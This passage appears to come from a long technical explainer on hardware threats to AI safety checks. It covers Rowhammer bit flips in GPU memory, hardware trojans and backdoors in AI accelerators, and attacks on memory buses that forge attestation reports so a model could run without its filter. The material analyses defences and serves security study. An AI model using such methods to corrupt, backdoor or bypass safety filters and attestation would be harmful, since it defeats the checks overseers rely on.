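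HBM cells are still vulnerable to the same physics. In a laboratory, researchers can connect memory chips to a test rig and control them directly, without a GPU in between. The GPUHammer paper cites tests of this kind in which HBM2 flipped bits after about 20,000 openings of a row. Yüksel and colleagues also produced their column effect in four HBM2 chips from Samsung, but their rig left the memory without a refresh for up to half a second, many times longer than a GPU would. Nobody seems to have shown that a program on a GPU can flip bits in HBM while refresh and the chip's own protections are working normally.

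The Next Web also mentions a report that the takeover can still work on the A100, a server GPU with HBM. The GPUThor paper argues only that the A100 uses the same class of error correction, so a triple flip would get past it in the same way. Nobody has caused a triple flip on an A100, and these tests did not produce even a single flip on one.

Data-centre cards are better at containing the errors that ECC detects. NVIDIA states in its guide to GPU memory errors that on the A100 and H100, an uncorrectable error affects only the application that encounters it, while other applications keep running and the card needs no reset. This should make it much harder to crash a shared card for all its users. Containment doesn't help with silent errors, because it isn't triggered when the card wrongly registers the data as repaired.

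So the published attacks don't show that anyone can disable the safety checks of a large chatbot on HBM accelerators. They are a more immediate concern for smaller deployments on workstation cards. A developer could also use both, for instance by running the main model on HBM accelerators and a small filter on a cheaper card.

### Checking the weights in memory

Because ECC can miss bit flips, software can also check for them. A checksum of the model file can't detect flips that happen after the weights are loaded into GPU memory, so LM-Fix, a system by Tahmasivand and colleagues, tests the model while it is in use. It gives the model a fixed test input of about 200 tokens and compares the last layer's output with a stored reference. The same weights and input should always give the same output, so any difference means something has changed. By default, the test runs after the model generates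 each reply and before the user sees it.

In experiments that injected bit flips in software, the test caught more than 94% of single flips and nearly 100% of cases where several bits had changed. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, it detected over 97% of 500,000 single flips. It added between about 1% and 7.7% to the running time. Multiple flips should be easier to detect, because if each had an independent 6% chance of escaping detection, three would all escape only about once in 4,600 cases. The single flips that escape are probably those that change a weight so little that rounding hides the difference.

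LM-Fix can also repair the errors it finds. It stores extra data about each layer, equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory, and can use this data to recalculate up to 50 damaged weights per layer. The repair is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.

These are good results against random flips, but the caveat about accidental faults applies here too, because an attacker can choose which bits to flip. An attacker who knows the test input could look for flips that don't change the test's result. Keeping the input secret and changing it often would make that harder. The test also runs on the GPU that may be compromised. This matters little if the attacker can flip only a few bits, but an attacker with the access GPUBreach achieved could read the test input and alter the test. Doing the comparison on a separate machine would be safer, though the GPU would still produce the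 numbers being compared.

Part of the reasoning in LM-Fix is out of date. Tahmasivand and colleagues suggested that less frequent tests could be enough, because an effective flip on a GPU had taken about 30 hours per bank. With ECC off, GPUThor found an exploitable flip in less than a minute. Testing the weights once a day would leave plenty of time for an attack, so LM-Fix's default of testing before every reply now looks like the right choice on vulnerable cards.

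### Stronger memory and fewer neighbours

ECC logs can give early warning of an attack. On a card like the A6000, thousands of single flips occur for every triple flip, and ECC logs the flips it corrects. An attacker who has to search for a useful error on the target card will therefore usually cause many corrected errors. Lin and colleagues point out that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops, so it is a poor measure of an attack's progress. A few thousand corrected errors should still alarm an operator. A failing memory chip could produce a similar record, so the right first response is probably to take the card out of service and then investigate.

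Better hardware would address the cause. Some server memory uses Chipkill, a stronger code that can correct the errors from an entire failed memory chip. Applied to GPUs it would deal with many double and triple flips, but it would need more storage and bandwidth than the present code. Another option is to store a longer checksum with each block of data. Random corruption passes a checksum of $t$ bits with a chance of about $1/2^t$, or one in 4 billion for 32 bits. The checksum has to depend on a secret key if the attacker can choose what to change. (Encrypting the memory hides its contents, but doesn't by itself reveal that a bit has flipped.)

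Memory makers can also count how often each row opens, instead of tracking only a few suspicious ones. An attacker then can't hide a row from the tracker, and the chip can refresh neighbouring rows before they reach the threshold. The industry has standardised this method for ordinary computer memory. Neither the counters nor the stronger codes can help cards already in use, which is why The Next Web describes GPUThor as a problem without a patch.

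For existing cards, the most dependable protection is to keep untrusted programs off them. Giving each customer a separate card prevents one customer from flipping bits in another's model, but it costs more because cloud companies share cards to avoid leaving them idle. Separate cards aren't enough if the customer's own software is hostile, since GPUBreach took over the host on a machine with only one user. A developer could therefore run the safety filter on a separate machine that accepts only text, with no customer code, no agent sandboxes and as little downloaded software as possible. An attacker on the main model's GPU could still corrupt that model, but none of these attacks could reach the filter's memory from there.

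## Malicious circuits and hidden triggers

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a circuit. It has a trigger, which activates under a particular condition, and a payload, which then does the harm. Unlike the memory weakness behind Rowhammer, a trojan is deliberate. The chip gives correct results until the trigger activates. *Jinn* (Dharsee and Criswell, 2023) lists payloads that leak secret keys, give an ordinary program the operating system's privileges, or crash the machine.

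Researchers have designed trojans that disable the safety checks a compiler adds to a program, and others that make an image model misread pictures the attacker chooses. They demonstrated these trojans on simulated processors, reconfigurable chips and small models, but not on the filter of a large chatbot. The claims that such trojans would be hard to find come mainly from their designers.

### Trojans, bugs and backdoors

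A design bug can have the same effect as a trojan. An attacker who knew about the error in Honeywell's 645 could have exploited it the same way, although nobody at Honeywell seems to have put it there on purpose. Investigators can rarely tell from a circuit whether a flaw was deliberate, so a careful saboteur might make a trojan look like a mistake.

A chip's maker may also build in secret access, for example to make repairs. The circuit could be identical to a trojan, except that the maker authorised it. That authorisation matters more for assigning blame than for security, because an outsider who learns the secret can use the access too.

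An attacker can put a backdoor in a model's weights without changing the chip. They might add pictures containing a small sticker to the training data, all with the same wrong label, so that the model learns to give that label whenever the sticker appears. The backdoor usually behaves the same way on any working chip, and a defender can look for it by examining the model.

An attacker can make an AI accelerator start miscalculating years early by swapping a few wires in its design. Heidary and Joardar (2026) describe this method in *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*. An adder gives the same sum whatever the order of its inputs, but the order affects which of its transistors wear out first. The attack stretches the definition of a trojan, because it adds no circuit and has no trigger except time. In simulation, four years of use reduced accuracy by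 an average of 51% for convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, and 14% for transformers. An engineer who found such a chip would probably blame ordinary ageing. But the attacker can't choose which answers go wrong, so the method is better suited to ruining an accelerator than to getting one dangerous request past a filter.

### Why ordinary testing misses a rare trigger

Engineers test a chip by giving it inputs and checking the outputs. A test of this kind can reveal a trojan only if it happens to set off the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a single secret 64-bit number, and engineers try a trillion random numbers. The chance that at least one of them is the secret is

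$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{64}}\right)^{10^{12}} \approx \frac{10^{12}}{2^{64}} \approx 5.4\times10^{-8}$$

or about one in 18 million. The result depends heavily on the length of the secret:

| Length of the trigger | Possible values | Chance that a trillion random tests hit it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | Practically certain |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 60% |
| 48 bits | 281 trillion | 0.35% |
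| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | 1 in 18 million |

At a billion tests per second, a trillion tests take about 17 minutes, while trying every 64-bit value takes about 585 years (Dharsee and Criswell give 507). A million machines sharing the work could finish in about five hours, so a tester with a data centre could find a 64-bit trigger. But the attacker can easily make the trigger longer. With 128 bits, the same million machines would need about $10^{16}$ years.

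### A trojan that disables a compiler's checks

A program that has reserved space for 1,024 characters must not write a 1,025th. In languages such as Rust, the compiler enforces this by inserting bounds checks, which compare the position with the length of the space and stop the program if the position is too high. Without the check, an attacker could take control of the program by sending an overlong input that overwrites neighbouring data.

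Dharsee and Criswell asked whether a chip could disable these checks through a part that nobody regards as security equipment. They assumed an attacker who can alter the design of an ordinary part of the processor, such as the one that adds and compares numbers. The attacker can also send input to a program running on the finished chip and knows how that program is arranged in memory. The payload flips one bit in the result of a comparison, so a position outside the reserved space counts as inside it.

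Picking out the right comparison is hard because a processor makes billions of others. The researchers designed two triggers to do this. With the first, the attacker runs an instruction that contains a secret 64-bit value and tells the circuit where in the program the targeted check is. A tester who stumbled on the secret value would probably still see nothing wrong, because the location given with it would almost never be that of a real check. The second trigger needs no message from the attacker because it recognises the sequence of operations that Rust's compiler produces around a bounds check. It worked even though modern processors often carry out operations in a different order from the program's.

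The researchers built three versions in gem5, a program that simulates a processor, and each took control of a Rust program. They also added a trojan to BOOM, a processor design used in research, and confirmed that it could disable Rust's checks there, but the chip was never manufactured. The trojan took three lines of design code and added 125 logic gates to a core of 303,092, an increase of about 0.04%. (The paper's table gives less than 0.001%, which doesn't match its gate counts.) The power the core uses regardless of activity rose by 0.12%.

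This is good evidence against the objection that a chip processes only bits, because the compiler generated bounds checks in a regular pattern that the circuit could match. Bounds checks also nearly always pass in normal use, so users wouldn't notice if the circuit forced them to pass. The same is true of a safety filter, which classifies nearly every request as safe.

A filter's threshold comparison would be harder to recognise by pattern than a bounds check, because developers write their filters in different ways, while a compiler inserts much the same bounds check everywhere. Even the bounds-check pattern depended on the compiler's settings, which the attacker would have to know in advance. The trigger that receives its target's location should be easier to adapt to filters, but the researchers didn't test this.

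They also argued that their triggers would evade four automatic detectors. UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust search a design for suspicious logic, and earlier research had found ways to disguise a trigger from all three. Bomberman searches for circuits that count events up to a limit, which neither trigger does. This reasoning is plausible, but the researchers did not report running the detectors on their design.

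### A backdoor that exists only inside the accelerator

*Evil from Within*, by Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, describes a hardware trojan that targets an AI model instead of a compiler's check. An accelerator can't hold a whole model at once, so it reads the weights from memory in small batches. The trojan replaces a few of these weights as they arrive. The model file and the copy in memory stay unchanged, so checksums match and a backdoor detector that examines the model finds nothing.

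The model usually doesn't exist when the chip is made, so the trojan has to leave the factory without replacement weights. The attacker later gets access to a device, copies its model, works out which weights to change and loads the replacements into the trojan. If the device is in a car, this could happen during a routine inspection. One person can tamper with the chip and another can prepare the weights, and neither needs the model's training data.

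The researchers used a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can reconfigure. The accelerator ran a model that recognises German traffic signs. When a patch covering 6.25% of the picture appeared on a stop sign, the backdoor was meant to make the model classify it as a right-of-way sign.

Because a trojan has little room for storage, the team looked for backdoors that change as few weights as possible. In software, seven changes were enough for a 90% success rate. Rounding the weights to the accelerator's 8-bit format weakened the backdoor, so the team used 30 changes and reached 78%. Further changes raised success only to about 83%. The model still recognised about 94% of ordinary test pictures, the same as the 8-bit model without a backdoor. The trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and no slower.

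This is a strong demonstration because the accelerator is a real product and the attack ran on a physical device. However, the attack required access twice, once to the device's design and once to the device after delivery. The team also loaded the replacement weights by reprogramming the FPGA, so they did not demonstrate the hidden loading channel that a chip with fixed circuits would need. The trojan locates its targets by their addresses in memory, so a new model could make it useless until the attacker gets access again. Small updates to the model may matter less, since in software tests with three other models, the backdoors still worked 79% to 92% of the time after further training.

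An attacker with access to the device could more easily change the weights in memory directly, but a later comparison with the originals would reveal the change. With the trojan, the attacker can make a change that this comparison doesn't detect.

### Half in the model and half in the chip

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits the backdoor between the model's weights and the hardware. It covers custom chips for small devices but not general-purpose GPUs. The attacker controls the chip's design or manufacture and can alter a few weights, for instance because the customer gives the model to the chip's supplier to install.

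The altered weights make one or three of the model's activations unusually high when a picture contains a small square. On a chip without the trojan, the model still gives the right answer. The trojan detects the high activation and raises the score of the attacker's chosen answer above all the others. For example, if a model scores a picture 9 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", the trojan might raise the "cat" score to 12.

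The researchers tested three types of network on four sets of images, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The version with one altered activation succeeded every time on the trojaned hardware, and the version with three succeeded 93% to 100% of the time. Without the trojan, pictures with the square produced the attacker's answer at most 0.6% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points.

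Backdoor detectors failed almost completely. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that changes a model's answers, and MNTD, which looks for statistical signs of tampering, caught none of the altered models. IBD-PSC and TED, which try to recognise individual pictures that contain a trigger, did no better than guessing. Both had easily recognised such pictures for an older backdoor held entirely in the weights, but they had little to find in the divided version because the model classified the pictures correctly. After further training, the backdoor still worked at least 89% of the time.

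STRIP and BBCAL, which need only a system's inputs and outputs, also performed close to chance, even when the researchers applied them to the model running on the trojaned hardware. This failure is more worrying because that system was actually giving wrong answers.

The evidence about the hardware is weaker. The researchers used design software to translate the circuit into logic gates and estimate its size and power, but they didn't manufacture it. The trojan added at most 0.10% to the chip's area. Its effect on power was larger, up to 3.4% on the smallest accelerator. The researchers call the trojan undetectable, but they ran no hardware tests because they considered them impractical.

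A trojan of this kind can also have more complicated triggers. In one experiment it acted only when squares appeared in two corners of the picture at the same time. The paper also describes a counter that would keep the trojan inactive until the chip had processed a certain number of inputs, so the chip could pass every test before delivery and fail months later.

| Study | What the attacker must reach | Test platform | Success | Added circuit | Detectors tested |
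|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dharsee and Criswell | The processor's design, then a program's input | Simulator and a research processor design | All three simulated attacks | 0.04% of gates | None |
| Warnecke and colleagues | The accelerator's design, then the device | Commercial design on an FPGA | 78% | 0.24% | None |
| Amgain and colleagues | The chip and the model's weights | Small image models and an unbuilt circuit | 93% to 100% | Up to 0.10% of area | Model detectors, which failed |

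### Honest chips that disagree

An attacker can also exploit small rounding differences between chips that work correctly. The squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01, add up to exactly 1, but an NVIDIA A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues used such differences as a backdoor trigger in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026).

Researchers altered an image model until its two highest scores for one chosen picture almost tied. A tiny rounding difference then decides the answer, so the model might label the picture a dog on one GPU and a cat on another. A company that tests the model on one type of GPU and runs it on another could miss the backdoor, even if it tested that picture.

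The researchers tried this with three image models on five NVIDIA GPU set-ups. It worked at least 94% of the time for nearly every pair of set-ups. The exception was one model on two versions of the A100, which calculated identically and so left no difference to exploit. The altered models typically kept 99.8% of their original performance. Making only one of the five set-ups give the wrong answer worked 64% to 99% of the time, depending on the model and the GPU.

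The attack is narrower than the trojans because it works only on pictures the attacker chose in advance. Success fell as the number of chosen pictures grew, and the attack became ineffective with more than four in one model. A developer can also remove most of the backdoors easily, because a single step of further training on clean data left only 0% to 6% of them working.

This doesn't seem to be a hardware compromise, even though the hardware determines when the backdoor acts. Nobody has tampered with the GPUs, and each one rounds in an acceptable way. Rowhammer is different because memory should never change data that no program wrote to. Here the weights were tampered with, so restoring the original weights would help, but replacing a GPU with another of the same model wouldn't.

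The case still matters for investigating suspect hardware, because an engineer who sees two GPUs give different results for the same picture may conclude that one is faulty or sabotaged when both are fine. A safety test on one type of GPU also doesn't fully show how a system will behave on another, so developers should repeat at least some tests on the hardware they will use.

### Searching for a circuit nobody has described

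If random tests are unlikely to set off a trigger, engineers can look for physical signs of the extra circuit, for example by comparing a chip's power use or timing with that of a trusted copy. But unaltered chips also differ from one another. If their power use varies with a standard deviation of 2% and a trojan adds 0.1%, measuring one chip is almost useless for detecting the trojan. Averaging 3,600 chips would reduce the uncertainty to 2%/60, or about 0.03%, which would make the extra 0.1% fairly clear. This works only if every chip in the batch has the trojan, so it can't find a single altered chip among thousands.

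The engineer also has to know the correct average, which requires trusted chips. If the trojan is in the original design, every copy contains it and no trusted chip exists. Dharsee and Criswell make this point about their own trojans, as do Warnecke and colleagues. Comparison is more promising against a factory that secretly alters a good design, since the designer may be able to get a clean sample made elsewhere.

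Imaging can reveal a malicious circuit without activating its trigger. Engineers photograph the chip layer by layer with an electron microscope and use software to reconstruct its circuits. Warnecke and colleagues consider this infeasible in practice because it requires expensive equipment and rare skills, and the investigator still has to find a malicious function in an unfamiliar circuit. They concede that governments have the resources but doubt that the method could cover many chips. This may be too pessimistic when the designer has a trusted layout, because the investigator can then compare the images with the layout instead of working out what an unknown circuit does.

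Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a design always behaves as specified, even under the rare conditions that might trigger a trojan. A proof that the comparison circuit is correct for all inputs and internal states should fail on Dharsee and Criswell's trojan, and a proof that an accelerator calculates with exactly the weights it receives should fail on Warnecke and colleagues' design. But someone must first think of these properties and have access to the design to check them. Customers usually have neither the design nor the right to inspect it, and Warnecke and colleagues object that verification would then fall to the company that may have inserted the trojan. A proof about the design also doesn't cover changes made later at the factory, and it wouldn't catch Heidary and Joardar's swapped wires because the altered adder is logically correct.

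The tools for checking AI chips are also immature. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues report in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that checking a design becomes difficult as it grows, while tests on a finished chip run at full speed but reveal little of what happens inside. They found no standard platform for testing the security of AI accelerators. Most of the research they reviewed was on GPUs, and much less was on newer types such as TPUs.

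| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | Faults and short triggers | Long or delayed triggers |
| Power and timing comparison | Larger additions, if trusted chips exist | Small circuits, and trojans in the original design |
| Imaging | Changes from a trusted layout | Malicious functions in an unfamiliar design |
| Formal verification | Any violation of a stated property | Properties nobody stated, and later changes at the factory |

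Some precautions can disrupt a trojan even if nobody has detected it. Warnecke and colleagues suggest changing the order in which the accelerator receives the weights, so that the trojan can't locate the ones it is meant to replace. Dharsee and Criswell propose that compilers vary the form of bounds checks, which would make the checks harder for a circuit to recognise. Both ideas need only software changes, though an attacker who expects them could presumably design a more flexible trigger.

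Comparing a chip's results with those of a different maker's chip can expose a trojan without anyone having to guess how it works. Spot checks on ordinary pictures would probably miss Warnecke and colleagues' backdoor, but if an uncompromised second chip repeats every important decision, the two chips' results will differ when the attacker triggers the backdoor.

### How far the demonstrations reach

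The sceptical case is fairly strong. None of these studies attacked a large language model or a data-centre accelerator. Warnecke and colleagues argue that their trojan would carry over to chips like Google's TPU because the architecture is similar, but they didn't test this. A large model also runs across many chips, and the software that divides the work among them may change with each release. Amgain and colleagues get around a similar problem by assuming that the attacker also controls the supplier's compiler, but that is a big assumption for a large AI company that writes much of its own software.

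A separate filter is much more like the models in these experiments than a language model's trained refusals are. Like those models, it is a classifier, often with only two possible outputs, and the attacker only needs it to output "safe" when a certain phrase appears. If trojans ever become a practical threat to AI safety checks, small filters on custom chips seem the most likely early targets.

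There is little evidence of hardware trojans in AI accelerators in actual use. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge a "lack of widespread observation of incidents" involving deep-learning accelerators. They cite two reports of hardware backdoors, in military-grade FPGAs and in modules that protect a computer's start-up, but neither concerns an AI accelerator. This doesn't rule out isolated cases, but it gives no reason to think that trojans in such chips are common.

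How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked. If engineers examined 1,000 randomly chosen accelerators from a fleet of a million with a perfect method and found nothing, they could rule out tampering with the shared design. But at 95% confidence, up to about 3,000 chips in the fleet could still have been altered.

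## What hardware can prove about itself

Customers can rarely inspect a chip's circuits, but many server chips can provide an attestation, a signed statement of what the chip is and what software it runs. A company that rents a remote GPU can use it to check that the machine has loaded the right model and safety filter before sending data. This works only if the part that signs the statement has not been compromised. In October 2025, researchers showed that it could be compromised on current servers with equipment costing less than $1,000.

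### From a fused key to a signed report

NVIDIA hasn't published a full description of how its H100 GPU attests. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced the process together from patents, open-source driver code and their own tests. It has four steps:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but making one requires the secret key.
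2. When the GPU starts, code fixed in the chip loads the first firmware, checks NVIDIA's signature on it and computes its hash, a kind of checksum. Later stages get similar treatment. Engineers call these hashes measurements and the process measured boot. The GPU then derives an attestation key from its fused secret and some of the measurements.
3. On request, the GPU uses this attestation key to sign a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
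4. A verifier, which is a program the user trusts, traces the certificates back to NVIDIA and asks whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It then checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values NVIDIA publishes for that firmware and driver. If any of them differs, the GPU fails.

The verifier uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a corrupt driver could otherwise supply a false one. It still depends heavily on NVIDIA, which provides the key, the certificates, the revocation service and the expected values. Makers of server processors are in a similar position. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that the maker knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. A dishonest maker, or someone who stole its records, could therefore forge reports without touching the machine.

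### Why the GPU depends on the CPU

Attestation is most useful together with confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate and encrypt a workload so that even the machine's operator shouldn't be able to read or alter it. On a CPU, the workload usually runs in a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that is never shared with the hypervisor, the program that manages a server's virtual machines. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel's older SGX can protect a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.

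NVIDIA's confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU, but it relies on the confidential virtual machine running on the CPU. The virtual machine holds the model and the user's data first, then agrees on encryption keys with the GPU and sends everything over an encrypted link. A remote user therefore needs two reports, one from the CPU and one from the GPU. On NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems, the links between GPUs are also encrypted, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

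Data must be unencrypted in the GPU's memory for the GPU to compute with it. That memory is in the same package as the processor, and Gu and colleagues expect that trying to probe it would very likely destroy the chip. A CPU's main memory is on removable modules, so its wiring is much easier to reach. An attacker who takes over the confidential virtual machine through that memory also controls the GPU's work, even if the GPU's own protections are intact.

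Gu and colleagues also found weaker points in the GPU's protections. Confidential mode hid nearly all of the GPU's control registers from the host, but 1,042 still returned values, and outsiders don't know what most of them do. The system encrypts the contents of commands to the GPU but leaves much of the information around them readable and changeable. The researchers think an attacker could use this to repeat, reorder or drop commands, which might partly undermine the computation.

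### What a valid report supports

Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation* describes the benefit of attestation as "increased confidence" that software is running in a protected area on an updated system. A valid signature by itself shows even less, only that someone with access to the key signed these measurements.

| Conclusion | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| This particular chip produced the report | Nobody else has the signing key |
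| The chip loaded the listed software | The start-up code and early firmware measured it correctly |
| The same software is still running | Nobody has changed it in memory since the measurement |
| The circuits contain no trojan | Someone has examined both the design and the finished chip |
| The software is safe | Someone has tested it against the relevant dangers |
| The machine is in a secure building | Someone trustworthy has confirmed where it is |

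The measurements are hashes of firmware and settings and don't cover the transistors, so a hardware trojan need not change them. An accelerator with Warnecke and colleagues' trojan could sign an accurate report and then compute with different weights.

As long as the key stays secret, a valid report can show that an operator hasn't quietly replaced the developer's filter with a weaker one. Like a valid proof of a computation, it doesn't show that the filter works well.

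### How repeated values leak

Server processors encrypt main memory with AES-XTS, which combines each block of data with a secret key and the block's address. The encryption is therefore deterministic, meaning that the same value at the same address always produces the same encrypted value, or ciphertext.

Suppose a filter writes its verdict to the same address after every request, and the rest of the memory block never changes. Someone watching the wires to the memory might see the values below, shortened to four characters.

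| Request | Verdict | Deterministic ciphertext | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | 7F3A | 4B90 |
| 2 | Safe | 7F3A | 19C4 |
| 3 | Unsafe | C20E | E85B |
| 4 | Safe | 7F3A | 02D7 |
| 5 | Unsafe | C20E | 9A61 |

The observer doesn't have the key but can easily see two patterns in the deterministic column. An observer who sent request 3 and knows it was harmful can infer that C20E means "unsafe", and therefore that request 5 was also judged unsafe. In the last column, the processor also mixes in a counter that changes with every write, so the repeats disappear.

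Most data doesn't repeat this regularly. A 128-bit block of random data has $2^{128}$ possible values, so an observer would almost never see the same one twice. Secret keys are random too, but a signing program may handle its key in small pieces that each have only a few possible values. The pattern of repeats can then reveal the key.

Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers used a value that changed on every write. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) describes schemes of this type, in which each 64-byte block has its own 64-bit version number. The version numbers alone take up an eighth as much space as the data, or about 125 GB for 1 TB of memory, and the processor also has to check them. Intel's server version dropped this protection when it expanded the encrypted memory from at most 512 MB to 1 TB.

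### Altered data without an alarm

Deterministic encryption reveals when data repeats, but even perfect secrecy would not detect tampering. If an attacker changes one bit of a ciphertext block, the processor decrypts the block as usual and gets 16 bytes of practically random data. Without a separate integrity check, it has no basis for rejecting them.

An attacker who blindly alters encrypted weights can't choose the new values, but will almost always insert at least one very large weight. A 16-byte block holds eight weights in the BF16 format. A random BF16 number has a 50% chance of having its highest exponent bit set, which makes it far larger than most real weights. The chance that at least one of the eight is that large is $1-1/2^8$, or 99.6%. Only about 3% of random blocks would contain an infinity or an invalid number, which software can easily catch.

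Blind changes to encrypted memory can do more than cause crashes. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) simulated encrypted memory in software and attacked the signing procedure of GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. The attack was only a proof of concept, because processors with this kind of memory encryption weren't yet available.

An integrity code is a checksum that depends on a secret key. The processor stores one with each block of memory and recalculates it whenever it reads the block, so it can detect corrupted data that would otherwise go unnoticed. *TME-Box* (2024) explains that if the codes don't match, Intel's optional integrity mode either raises a hardware error or returns a fixed pattern instead of the data.

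An attacker can still record a block and its integrity code, then put both back after the block has changed. In the toy example, replacing C20E with an earlier 7F3A would change "unsafe" to "safe", and the old code would still match. Preventing this replay requires a trustworthy record of which version is the latest, such as the version numbers in early SGX.

AMD also advertises SEV-SNP as protecting integrity, but by a different method. The processor keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory and blocks the hypervisor from changing pages it doesn't own. This is a sensible defence against hostile software, but a device attached to the memory wiring can bypass the check because its changes never pass through the processor.

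### Three devices on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers disclosed three attacks on the memory bus, the wiring that connects the processor to the memory. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the two.

| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Reads encrypted data | Recovered an SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects memory accesses | Read and changed data under SGX's protection, and also worked on AMD servers |
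| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Reads encrypted data | Recovered keys for forging SGX and TDX reports, and a program's signing keys on AMD |

SecurityWeek reported that the WireTap team took its key from a machine in "fully trusted status". Battering RAM's interposer cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed the attack with the University of Birmingham. Both attacks applied to servers with DDR4 memory, so a customer could have hoped that newer machines were safe.

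*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can observe DDR5 memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, but a dishonest operator already does.

On Intel machines with the latest security status, the researchers recovered the key that certifies other attestation keys. They could then sign SGX or TDX reports for unprotected software. AMD's newest server processors have a feature that hides a virtual machine's ciphertext from the hypervisor, but the ciphertext is still visible on the memory bus, and the researchers recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine.

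The attack also defeated GPU attestation without extracting a key from the GPU. The team forged the CPU's report and presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran unprotected. An operator could presumably bypass a safety filter the same way, by showing users a report that includes the filter while running the model without it.

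Better protection for attestation keys wouldn't stop every attack. The team also attacked Secret, a cryptocurrency network with a market value of about $57 million, by reading one of its private keys from protected memory. They used that key to obtain the network's master key without forging an attestation report.

*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) argues that faking a valid TDX or SEV-SNP report requires cutting-edge expertise in hardware security. Inventing an attack like TEE.fail probably does require such expertise, but it is doubtful that repeating one does, since Chuang and colleagues think computer hobbyists could do it.

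### Forgery without opening the case

In May 2026, a team forged reports for one generation of AMD processors using software alone. AMD had designed SEV-SNP so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't expose the signing keys of newer firmware. In simplified form, the chip derives the key for firmware version $v$ from a secret seed $S$ by applying a one-way function $H$ repeatedly:

$$K_v = H^{255-v}(S)$$

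Version 8 can compute version 7's key by applying $H$ once more, but it can't reverse $H$ to get version 9's. Anyone with the seed can compute all of them. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, recovered the seed on EPYC Milan, the first generation with SEV-SNP. They could then forge a valid report for any firmware version, so the version number in a Milan report no longer shows that the machine is up to date. Their attacker has full control of the host's software and can replace its firmware, but doesn't need to touch the hardware. They didn't demonstrate the attack on later generations.

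*TDXRay* (2026) describes another attack that runs entirely in software on the host. The attack leaks information by tracking which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses, but it doesn't forge reports. The researchers notified Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies that publicly rely on confidential computing for private AI services.

### Repairs that depend on the building

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated an update can't change the memory encryption circuits in existing processors. Intel's optional integrity mode, available on newer Xeon processors, offers extra protection against Battering RAM. WireTap and TEE.fail don't alter any data, so the integrity codes still match and the mode can't stop them.

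New chips could protect memory better. *Secure Scattered Memory* reports that its own design prevents replay with a 10% slowdown compared with AES-XTS, which suggests that large protected memories needn't be impractically slow. *SecDDR* (2022) proposed putting secret keys in the memory modules as well, but users would then have to trust the memory maker too. As of 2026, Sakurai doesn't consider it realistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

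Most current fixes instead try to show who has physical control of a machine. In Intel's scheme, described in a draft internet standard by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), the owner signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to it. AMD can already issue keys that link a report to a registered cloud provider. Sakurai's system works on processors from several makers and added about 5 milliseconds to each verification. Proof of Cloud keeps a shared registry of machines and their locations, and its members vote on additions.

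An owner's certificate can expose a forged report because a stolen signing key is tied to the chip it came from. If an attacker extracts a key from a server at home, the report will carry the identity of that server, which no reputable cloud provider will have certified. The method fails if the key came from one of the provider's servers, perhaps extracted before delivery. Sakurai explicitly leaves out such supply-chain attacks and physical access to the owner's machines. Proof of location also does little against the Milan attack, since an intruder could carry it out remotely, even on a server in a well-guarded building.

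### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD both replied that these attacks fall outside what they promised. Intel pointed to a paper it published in 2021 and described its memory encryption as providing "limited confidentiality protection" and no protection against tampering or replay by attackers with physical access. It declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. After the TEE.fail attack, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirmed that this position hadn't changed. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for mitigations.

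Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is exactly the threat this technology is supposed to address. The makers had stated the limit years earlier, so they didn't invent it as an excuse. But the objection has merit, because people often describe confidential computing as protection from the cloud provider, which can open its own servers. The boundary is unclear even among specialists. Gu and colleagues, for example, describe NVIDIA's threat model as covering attackers with physical access to the host.

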